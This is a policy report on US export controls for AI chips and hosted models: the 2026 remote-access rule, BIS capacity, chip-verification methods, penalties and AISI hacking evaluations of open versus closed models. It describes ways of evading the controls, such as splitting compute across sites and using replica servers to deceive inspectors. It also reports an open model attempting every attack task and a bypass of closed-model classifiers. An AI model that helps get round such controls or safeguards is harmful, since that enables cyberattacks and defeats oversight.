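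The supplier needs a licence if it knows such customers will get a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster puts this at more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. That threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a middle-tier country import each year without a licence.

The threshold is also far below what a developer needs for a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount that triggered the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. The new rule therefore affects companies that adapt smaller models or run finished ones, as well as those that train the largest. BIS says it is concerned about both training and running advanced models.

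Several details make the threshold harder to apply than a simple count of chips:

- **Linked sites.** The computing power of several data centres counts together if they share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. A cloud company with a global network may have to add up its Chinese customers' use across many countries.
- **Several customers.** Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies", and Wiley of power provided to "an entity". If BIS adds customers together, ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold. If it counts each one separately, none would.
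- **Later changes.** If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, the duty to get a licence falls on whoever makes the change, even if that company bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.
- **Foreign-made servers.** Products made abroad often escape US export rules if they contain only a small share of American content. That allowance does not apply here, so building the chips into a foreign server does not remove the licence requirement.

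Customers could split their computing among unconnected data centres to stay below the threshold. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links. It would work better for answering users' questions with a finished model, since each site can run its own copy.

BIS reviews licence applications for remote access case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or videos. A Shanghai retailer could rent thousands of chips in Frankfurt for this purpose without triggering the new requirement. BIS considers this large commercial use harmless, but the exemption depends on the customer's purpose. A cloud company can rarely verify that purpose, and the same chips could also train a language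 model.

A separate part of the rule restricts destinations by restoring older licence requirements for several groups of countries and adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. For these five countries, the requirement applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions, but their data centres remain subject to the remote-access control.

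The table shows how both parts of the rule apply to a new shipment of H100-class chips, assuming that the supplier knows who the customers are, the site has no other Chinese customers and the buyer is not Chinese-owned.

| Data centre | Operator's headquarters | Main customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Germany | German manufacturers | No |
| Frankfurt | Germany | Shanghai AI company using 5,000 chips | Yes, because of remote access |
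| Frankfurt | Germany | Shanghai AI company using 500 chips | No, below the threshold |
| Frankfurt | Germany | Shanghai retailer's recommender system | No, exempt |
| Johor, Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| Johor, Malaysia | United States | Malaysian banks | No, but the supplier must report |
| Johor, Malaysia | United States | Shanghai AI company using 5,000 chips | Yes, because of remote access |
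| Virginia | United States | Shanghai AI company using 5,000 chips | No, because nothing is exported |

The last case arises because BIS wrote the control for chips that are sent abroad or change use there. A Chinese company may therefore find it legally simpler to rent chips in the United States than in Germany. American officials can investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Germany, but the rule does not require the operator to identify the customer. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, could let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of remote access directly.

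Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which suggests BIS expects the fear of losing future chips to be a strong incentive. Johnson applies the 90 days to companies with pending chip sales, but those have a different concession, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

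BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require licences for more chip exports, lower their standing in the export-control system or put the companies involved on the Entity List. Governments in South-East Asia therefore have a reason to watch their data centres, even though the licence requirement applies to companies.

The rest of the rule concerns chip production and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. Factories now have fewer ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This makes it harder for a company to design its own AI chips and have them made in another country instead of renting Nvidia's.

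### Rented chips or hosted models?

The rule targets rented chips. A Chinese developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia to train a model or run its own chatbot is using computing power in the ordinary sense. If the cluster is above the threshold, the data centre's chip supplier needs a licence.

A company in Shanghai that sends questions to an American developer's model also uses chips, but it does not control them or choose what software they run. The Bureau of Industry and Security discusses computing power, not access to finished models, in its summary and explanation of the control. The rule does not put a model on the control list or require a developer to get a licence for each foreign user.

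BIS could still argue that the rule covers some hosted services, because it applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a company. If a data centre devoted 1,000 H100s to answering one Chinese customer's questions, officials might call that indirect access. The developer could reply that it was selling answers, and that a customer who cannot run its own software has no access to the computing power. BIS's old advice on hosted software supports the developer's argument.

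Few customers would use enough computing power for the argument to matter. Suppose one H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many users at once. At that rate, 760 of them would produce about 66 billion tokens a day. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, those would total about 32 billion tokens, or half a day's work for the 760 chips. If the chips were ten times slower, the work would take five days. Spread over several weeks, it would use far less computing power than the threshold, so the rule would do little against distillation even if it were read broadly.

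### First reactions

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, whom it describes as Nvidia's former chief executive. It says Huang had stepped down days earlier after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips. According to Johnson, reports say she helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

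The scandal probably affected the timing of the 132-page rule more than its content. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a measure to keep Chinese AI companies from using chips in other countries, and that it could help the department answer its critics.

Most of the early detailed comment comes from lawyers who advise the affected companies. Morrison Foerster says that the changes will have "major implications" for many kinds of business, and that industry had expected only some of them. It advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment. It also doubts BIS's view of earlier arrangements, which matters most to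 data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before the rule.

Allied governments appear to have said little in public about the new rule so far. They and industry protested against the Diffusion Rule before BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. Most of them have less to object to this time, because the new rule drops the worldwide licence requirement and the country quotas. Singapore, Malaysia and the other three named countries have more reason to complain, since their own companies now need licensed suppliers while American competitors operating there do not. Companies and governments can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

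## What must a government be able to do to enforce these controls?

To enforce a limit on AI access, a government has to define what the limit covers, decide applications in time, and detect, prove and punish breaches. In the United States, most of this work falls to BIS, which Timura and Toussaint describe as a 500-person agency. It also controls exports ranging from aircraft to firearms and investigates imports for the president's tariffs.

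### Staff, money and waiting times

BIS grew slowly from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, which also found no long-term workforce plan. The administration now wants a much faster expansion, mostly for enforcement. The table combines budget totals from the trade lawyer Torres (2026) with enforcement figures that Kessler (2026) gave a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

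| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told the committee that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked for only 38 more positions in the licensing unit, for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement. The money would therefore do more to catch violators than to speed up licensing decisions.

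BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* says it processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, approved 85 per cent and took 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the current leadership for the slowdown in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But the average was already 60 days in 2024, President Biden's last full year in office, according to BIS, so most of the increase came then.

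The law gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but exporters report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, 56 per cent of respondents said their applications took more than 180 days on average. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and exporters with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years.

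These reports and BIS's average can both be accurate, because BIS averages only the applications it has processed. An agency that clears easy cases quickly and leaves hard ones undecided will report a good average. Britain publishes a more useful figure, the share of cases that officials finish within a set time. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), British officials complete about nine in ten individual applications within 60 working days, or twelve weeks. They made roughly 10,900 such decisions in 2025.

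### How many licences would a hosted model need?

The number of licence applications a government must process depends on which customers the rules cover. If a developer needed a licence for each of the 160 or so organisations in a programme like Project Glasswing, BIS's workload would rise by half a per cent. If it needed one for each of 100,000 foreign business customers, a hypothetical but modest number for a popular service, BIS would have more than three years of extra work at its current volume.

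Licensing individual users would overwhelm BIS. Applications for one million of Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users would equal 33 years of work at its 2025 rate. Even at one hour each, the applications would occupy about 500 people for a year, roughly the entire BIS staff.

Waiting times also matter more for models than for machine tools. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a customer who waited 62 days for a licence to use Fable 5 would have gone without it for two-fifths of the time before the newer model came out.

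A government can give the provider one licence that covers every customer who meets certain conditions, so that officials don't have to decide a separate application for each customer. They do have to check whether the provider applies the conditions properly.

### Ten ways to check chips and data centres

BIS mainly checks exports by visiting the buyer. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. Even with all 25 of BIS's current overseas officials in place that year, each would have averaged about 65 checks, on goods of every kind.

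In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put into practice within about a year, and rated ten. "Adaptable" in the table means a similar method already exists but needs some changes. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results.

| Method | What it shows | Readiness | Effectiveness | What it can miss |
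|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Whether the paperwork matches the authorised route | Adaptable | Low | Forged papers, later resale |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at the site | In use | High | Dummy servers, undeclared sites |
| Fixed-camera inspection | Which chips the cameras can see | Adaptable | Medium | Faked video |
| Video tour that an auditor directs | Which chips staff can show on demand | Adaptable | Medium | Staged or faked scenes |
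| Random return requests | Whether chosen chips are still in the country | New | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Response-time measurement | How far a running chip can be from a known server | New | High | Chips in transit or storage |
| Enhanced customer checks | Who the buyer is and who owns it | In use | Medium | Hidden owners, changes after the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the exporter did its checks | Adaptable | Medium | Customers the exporter never reports |
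| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Whether the stated use is plausible | Adaptable | Low | A convincing front company |
| Audits of computing supplied | How much computing each customer received | New | Medium | Use that a customer splits among providers |

Inspections are useful only if inspectors can detect deception. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines work and to check the credentials of everyone who shows them round.

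Response-time measurement checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. The reply includes proof of the chip's identity. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the line could be congested. Evaders might also take over one of the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check.

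Random return requests are a cruder way to detect diverted chips. BIS would name a few chips by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Twenty random requests would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip if the operator had diverted 10 per cent of its chips, and an 18 per cent chance if it had diverted 1 per cent. BIS would first need a register of which company owns which chip, and it doesn't have one.

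For rented computing, auditors would examine logs and bills. They would calculate total operations by multiplying a chip's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips. For example, 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The study predates the November 2026 rule, which sets its threshold in computing capacity rather than total operations. An auditor enforcing that rule would need to know how many chips a customer could use at one time, including any left idle.

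Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, for example by using response times to decide which sites to visit. They also note that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s because they focused on facilities and materials Iraq had declared. BIS could make the same mistake if it only confirmed that registered chips were in registered places. BIS would also need outside auditors to do much of the work, and the United States has no system for accrediting them.

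### Checking a hosted model

When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the government needs to find out who is using the model and doesn't need to find the chips. The evidence is in the developer's access logs, which can record the account, time, network address and length of each request. Together with the developer's identity records, the logs show whether an account that used a restricted model had passed the required checks.

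An auditor could draw a random sample of accounts and ask the provider for the evidence it used to approve each one. If the provider had skipped the checks on 1 per cent of its accounts, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one unchecked account. But if 1,000 of 10 million accounts belonged to barred users who had passed the checks, a sample of that size would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one. Audits can therefore expose a careless provider, but they are a poor way to find individual barred users. A regulator could supplement them by having testers try to open accounts with false papers.

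The provider writes its own logs, so a dishonest one could omit records. Auditors could compare the logs with bills and with the computing power the model's servers used. Ansari notes that the EU, US and British approaches to AI have all relied on developers' own figures for computing, with no independent technical way to verify them. Chips that count their own operations could provide one, but chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough into use.

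Auditors can check whether users are eligible without reading their prompts. An investigator who suspects an attack needs to read them, and should need stronger legal grounds to do so. A complete shutdown is much easier to check than a partial restriction, because anyone with an account can see whether the model answers.

### The Cloud Security Act

Providers often notice misuse before the government does, but American law generally forbids them to give the government customers' records or content. The Cloud Security Act would make an exception by letting cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The bill was introduced on 30 June and referred to the House Judiciary Committee (U.S.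 Congress, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

John Moolenaar, the bill's co-sponsor, said it would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the sponsors' summary describes only voluntary reports. The confusion may come from a January 2026 draft bill in the U.S. Congress, also by Gottheimer, which would have ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers.

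A voluntary system works best for providers that already want to help. Others have reasons to stay silent, because they may lose a customer by reporting, and a report gives officials evidence of what the provider knew, which liability often depends on. The sponsors also describe customers who rent chips, so it is unclear whether the exception would benefit a developer that sells only a model's answers.

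### Penalties and proof

BIS's *Penalties* page lists maximum criminal penalties of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and bar a company from dealing in American exports.

In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-largest penalty in BIS's history. It had moved assembly and testing of some equipment to South Korea after BIS restricted one of the company's customers. Miller & Chevalier explain that the company's compliance staff wrongly concluded that the finished machines were foreign products because they judged origin by a test from import law that does not appear in the export regulations. The penalty was the legal maximum and twice the value of the shipments, which were therefore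 worth about $126 million.

The same formula produces odd results for a hosted AI service. A year's subscription might cost a few hundred dollars, so the fixed maximum of $374,474 would apply. A provider with 1,000 barred accounts could face $374 million in penalties if BIS counted each account as a violation, but at most $374,474 if it treated them all as a single failure of screening. A provider that does not know which count BIS will use has a strong reason to switch a model off for everyone.

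The Commerce Department considers the current limits on fines too low. In testimony, its export enforcement chief compared them with fines of about $1.2 million per violation under arms-export law (Department of Commerce, 2026). *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would adopt that figure and raise the alternative limit, which is based on the transaction's value, to four times that value. Under the bill, Applied Materials could have faced a fine of more than $500 million.

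Larger fines deter companies only if they expect BIS to catch them. BIS says its civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a $95 million penalty on the chip-design software company Cadence made up nearly nine-tenths of the civil total. Many of the 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 concerned guns, aircraft parts or money laundering rather than AI. Some former officials allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

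Some violations come from ignorance, and BIS can prevent those more cheaply than it can punish them. When it fined the German manufacturer Bosch $36 million in June 2026, it said the company's small compliance team lacked the expertise to handle a new rule. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also describes less engagement with industry. BIS, however, reports answering 35,516 enquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than a year earlier. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion among exporters.

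### Why the government needs its allies

A refusal achieves little if another supplier accepts the customer. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 per cent of companies with delayed licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the order. These companies want faster licences, and their answers cover industrial goods as well as technology, but customers can usually switch AI services more easily than factory equipment.

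Agreement among supplier countries is hard to maintain because each country that refuses a customer makes that customer more valuable to those that don't. BIS says recent trade agreements commit several partners to align their controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement, but it admits that gaps remain, especially for chipmaking equipment. Its annual report mentions no agreement on access to AI models. Allied cooperation also wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from serving the customer.

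Allies can also help gather evidence. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but it usually needs the local government's help to search an office or arrest a suspect. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that American officials can trace chips through foreign owners without formal agreements on records and inspections. Foreign resellers of hosted models pose the same problem. Warren asked BIS whether it still sends staff to the international groups that coordinate export controls, and whether it restricts routine talks with trading partners. Her questions don't prove that BIS has withdrawn, but withdrawing would make this help harder to get.

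The United States would also have to tell its allies what it wants them to restrict, because they can't apply a test that it keeps secret.

### Criteria, notice, reasons and appeal

Published criteria let developers prepare and allies adopt the same rule. Officials can publish them without revealing classified tests. The criteria should also cover how a company can get a restriction lifted.

Advance notice of a rule gives a provider time to separate permitted users from barred ones. For chips, notice has a serious drawback, because buyers can stockpile them before the rule takes effect. Users of a hosted model can't stockpile access, though they could rush to copy its abilities through distillation. A few days' notice is therefore usually an acceptable risk unless officials have evidence of an attack in progress.

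A company can fix the fault or dispute the facts if the government explains its decision. The export regulations already require BIS to tell ordinary licence applicants that it intends to refuse, explain why and give them 20 days to reply. Anthropic received no such explanation with the June 2026 letter.

An appeal should go to somebody who did not make the decision. The regulations send most appeals to the under secretary who heads BIS, Kessler. If Anthropic had appealed against the June letter by this route, it would have been asking Kessler to overrule his superior, Lutnick. A customer such as Legion LegalTech is in an even weaker position, because it never applied for anything and received no letter. A fair system would also let customers who lose access challenge the decision.

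Congress is considering some of these safeguards. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim announced a bill in June to reform BIS licensing. Every is-informed letter would need interagency review and would lapse within 60 days unless BIS published the underlying restriction, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security* (Office of Senator Kevin Cramer). BIS would also have to explain how its officers apply a presumption of denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1.

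The 60-day limit would not have helped during Anthropic's outage, which lasted 18 days, but interagency review, which officials skipped for the June letter, might have. The bill would make it harder for officials to keep a secret restriction in place for months, but would not guarantee companies a hearing before they had to shut down a service.

Another bill aims to reduce the licensing backlog. It would direct BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Applicants still waiting after 120 days would learn the status of their case and the reasons for the delay (congress.wiki, *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill text from the U.S. Congress would also require BIS to report how many applications are "on hold without action", as well as average and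 median processing times. This would let Congress see old, undecided cases, which averages of completed ones leave out.

### What each instrument demands

| Instrument | What must be known | Who bears the duty | What the state needs | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The item, recipient, destination and purpose | The developer or exporter | A clear definition, technical reviewers and timely decisions | A backlog, or a shutdown because the provider can't separate its users |
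| User screening | Identity, ownership and sometimes purpose | The provider, its resellers and business customers | Auditors, access to records and a legal route for reporting suspicions | Barred users with false or borrowed identities, and many false alarms |
| Security certification | Safeguards, staff, owners and stock | The organisation that holds the chips or weights | Inspectors, accredited assessors and the host country's consent | Misuse by an approved user of a secure site |
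| Cloud-region rule | The site's location and operator, and in some rules the customers' parent companies and computing use | The data centre and its chip supplier | Usage records, inspections abroad and allied help | Customers who hide their parent company or split their computing among sites |

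## Do the controls keep capability from the people they target?

Even if a provider follows every rule on licences and screening, the attackers it turns away can use another model. Whether the controls have then failed depends on the government's aim, which may have been to deny adversaries an ability permanently, delay them, make their attacks more expensive, or give defenders time to repair their systems. Most of the evidence concerns hacking and comes from tests that compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights.

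### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known weakness in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 started with access to the network and had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens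 each.

The table also includes the American average on ExploitBench, taken from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the previous best open-weight model.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with full code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
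| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two strongest |

Kimi K3 was clearly well behind. A model that achieved full code execution on one such task in ten would have only about a 1 per cent chance of failing all 41. But ExploitBench covers a single piece of software, and Kimi K3's hosting setup limited which other tests the institutes could run. The simulated network was also easier than a real one, because nobody defended it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 did much better than GLM-5.2 on one set of challenges, where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but that Kimi K3 had no verified successes on a harder set.

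The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. With the safeguards on, the closed models give an ordinary customer much less help with an attack, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. For a criminal who couldn't get past the classifiers on a model such as Fable 5, the weaker open model may already have been more useful. The measured gap in capability matters more for an attacker who has stolen a closed model's weights or found a reliable bypass.

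### How far behind are open models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, had measured the gap for earlier models. It put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Several measurements have followed. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report an index that combines many hacking tests. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model with one of the two models that the US Commerce Department had restricted in June. For general ability, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of an open model's weights and that of the first public closed model with the same score in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

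| Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, as of October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | 6–7 months |
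| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | New simulated networks | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2 months |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability | Fable 5, June 2026 | 6 months |

The figures are not all comparable, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The GLM-5.3 gap is measured as of October, so it is longer than it would have been on release day. Z.ai's own tests also showed GLM-5.3 in a better light. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, by Z.ai's account, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known weaknesses.

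The comparison with Mythos 5 is the most important for judging the June order. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are close. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

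Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 145 days after Commerce sent Anthropic its letter. If the department had kept its licence requirement in force, it would by then have been restricting access to a hacking ability that the public could get for free from another model. The letter had cited military-intelligence users in China, and the company that published Kimi's weights is in Beijing. If the aim was to deny those users the ability permanently, no licence requirement on an American service could have achieved it.

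Closed models have also improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack in every finished run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro has done so. A government can therefore still delay its adversaries, but only by restricting each new generation of models.

Even then, developers cause more of the delay than governments do. Open models lag because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their weights. A licence or screening rule delays access only if it stops people from using the closed model in the months before an open one catches up, and barred users have opened thousands of accounts. The longest delay a control could produce is therefore the gap between closed and open models, and the real delay is probably shorter.

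### Do attackers pay more?

Attackers who switch to open models often save money. In AISI's July tests, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Weaker models fail more often, so their lower prices save an attacker less. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, an attacker would need ten attempts on average for each success, compared with about one and a half for the strongest closed models. If each Kimi K3 attempt cost half as much, a success would still cost roughly three times as much. In a real network, each failure could also alert the victim.

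That extra cost disappears once an open model becomes reliable. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42, according to Martin. Attackers don't need a frontier model to exploit old software and weak passwords, so restrictions on hosted models can make only the most difficult attacks more expensive, and only for a while.

### What defenders did with their lead

Opponents of access controls argue that the controls are pointless because the targets can wait a few months for a substitute or use a slightly weaker model, while law-abiding users lose a good tool. Supporters reply that a few months are valuable if defenders have the model during that time, because attackers cannot exploit a weakness that a company has already repaired, however good their models become. The disagreement is about whether defenders repair their software faster than open models improve.

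Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the main test so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. These results support the claim that a lead helps defenders.

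Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious weaknesses to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Anthropic pointed out that they were still within the customary 90 days for a fix, but the backlog continued. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger and found 202 recorded fixes among 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, which is still less than 2 per cent of the findings.

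The ledger understates how useful the project was, since Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. But the number of findings overstates the danger. Of the weaknesses that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding weaknesses. Mozilla's experience is evidence against that claim, but if the claim is right, defenders gain little from early access.

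Patches also help attackers for a short time, because they show where the weakness was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore benefit fully from a lead only once users have installed the patch.

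Forecasts of what would happen when open models caught up have differed widely. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights that month. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level with little visible harm. Then came a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly keeps to his view but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He adds that finding a weakness is only one of several things that must go right for an attack to succeed.

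The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show how valuable the lead was. The danger may have been smaller than people feared, or half a year of repairs may have reduced it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos in April 2026.

### How long is a restriction worth keeping?

A restriction no longer keeps a capability from anyone once an equivalent open model is released. If that happens *L* days after the closed model's release, and the government acts *s* days after the closed model's release, the restriction can be useful for at most *L − s* days. For Mythos 5, the open equivalent came after 148 days and Commerce acted on the third day, which gives the 145 days above. Sometimes this period is zero. According to Anthropic's tests, less capable models could already do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

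Defenders have less time than this, because a repair takes time to write and install. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious weakness. Industry convention allows up to 90 days before a weakness is published, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update. Assuming users need those 45 days, the table shows the last day on which defenders can report a weakness and still have users protected before an open model catches up. Days are counted from when defenders get the model.

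| Gap | If the patch takes two weeks | If the patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | Day 61 | Too late from the start |
| 5 months (150 days) | Day 91 | Day 15 |
| 7 months (210 days) | Day 151 | Day 75 |

When maintainers are slow to release patches, most of the lead passes before it protects anyone. Money and staff for maintainers may therefore do more good than another month of restriction. The table also shows why defenders should get the model first and keep their access to it. The June order cut off Project Glasswing's members along with everyone else, so even the American organisations on Commerce's list lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of its 148-day lead.

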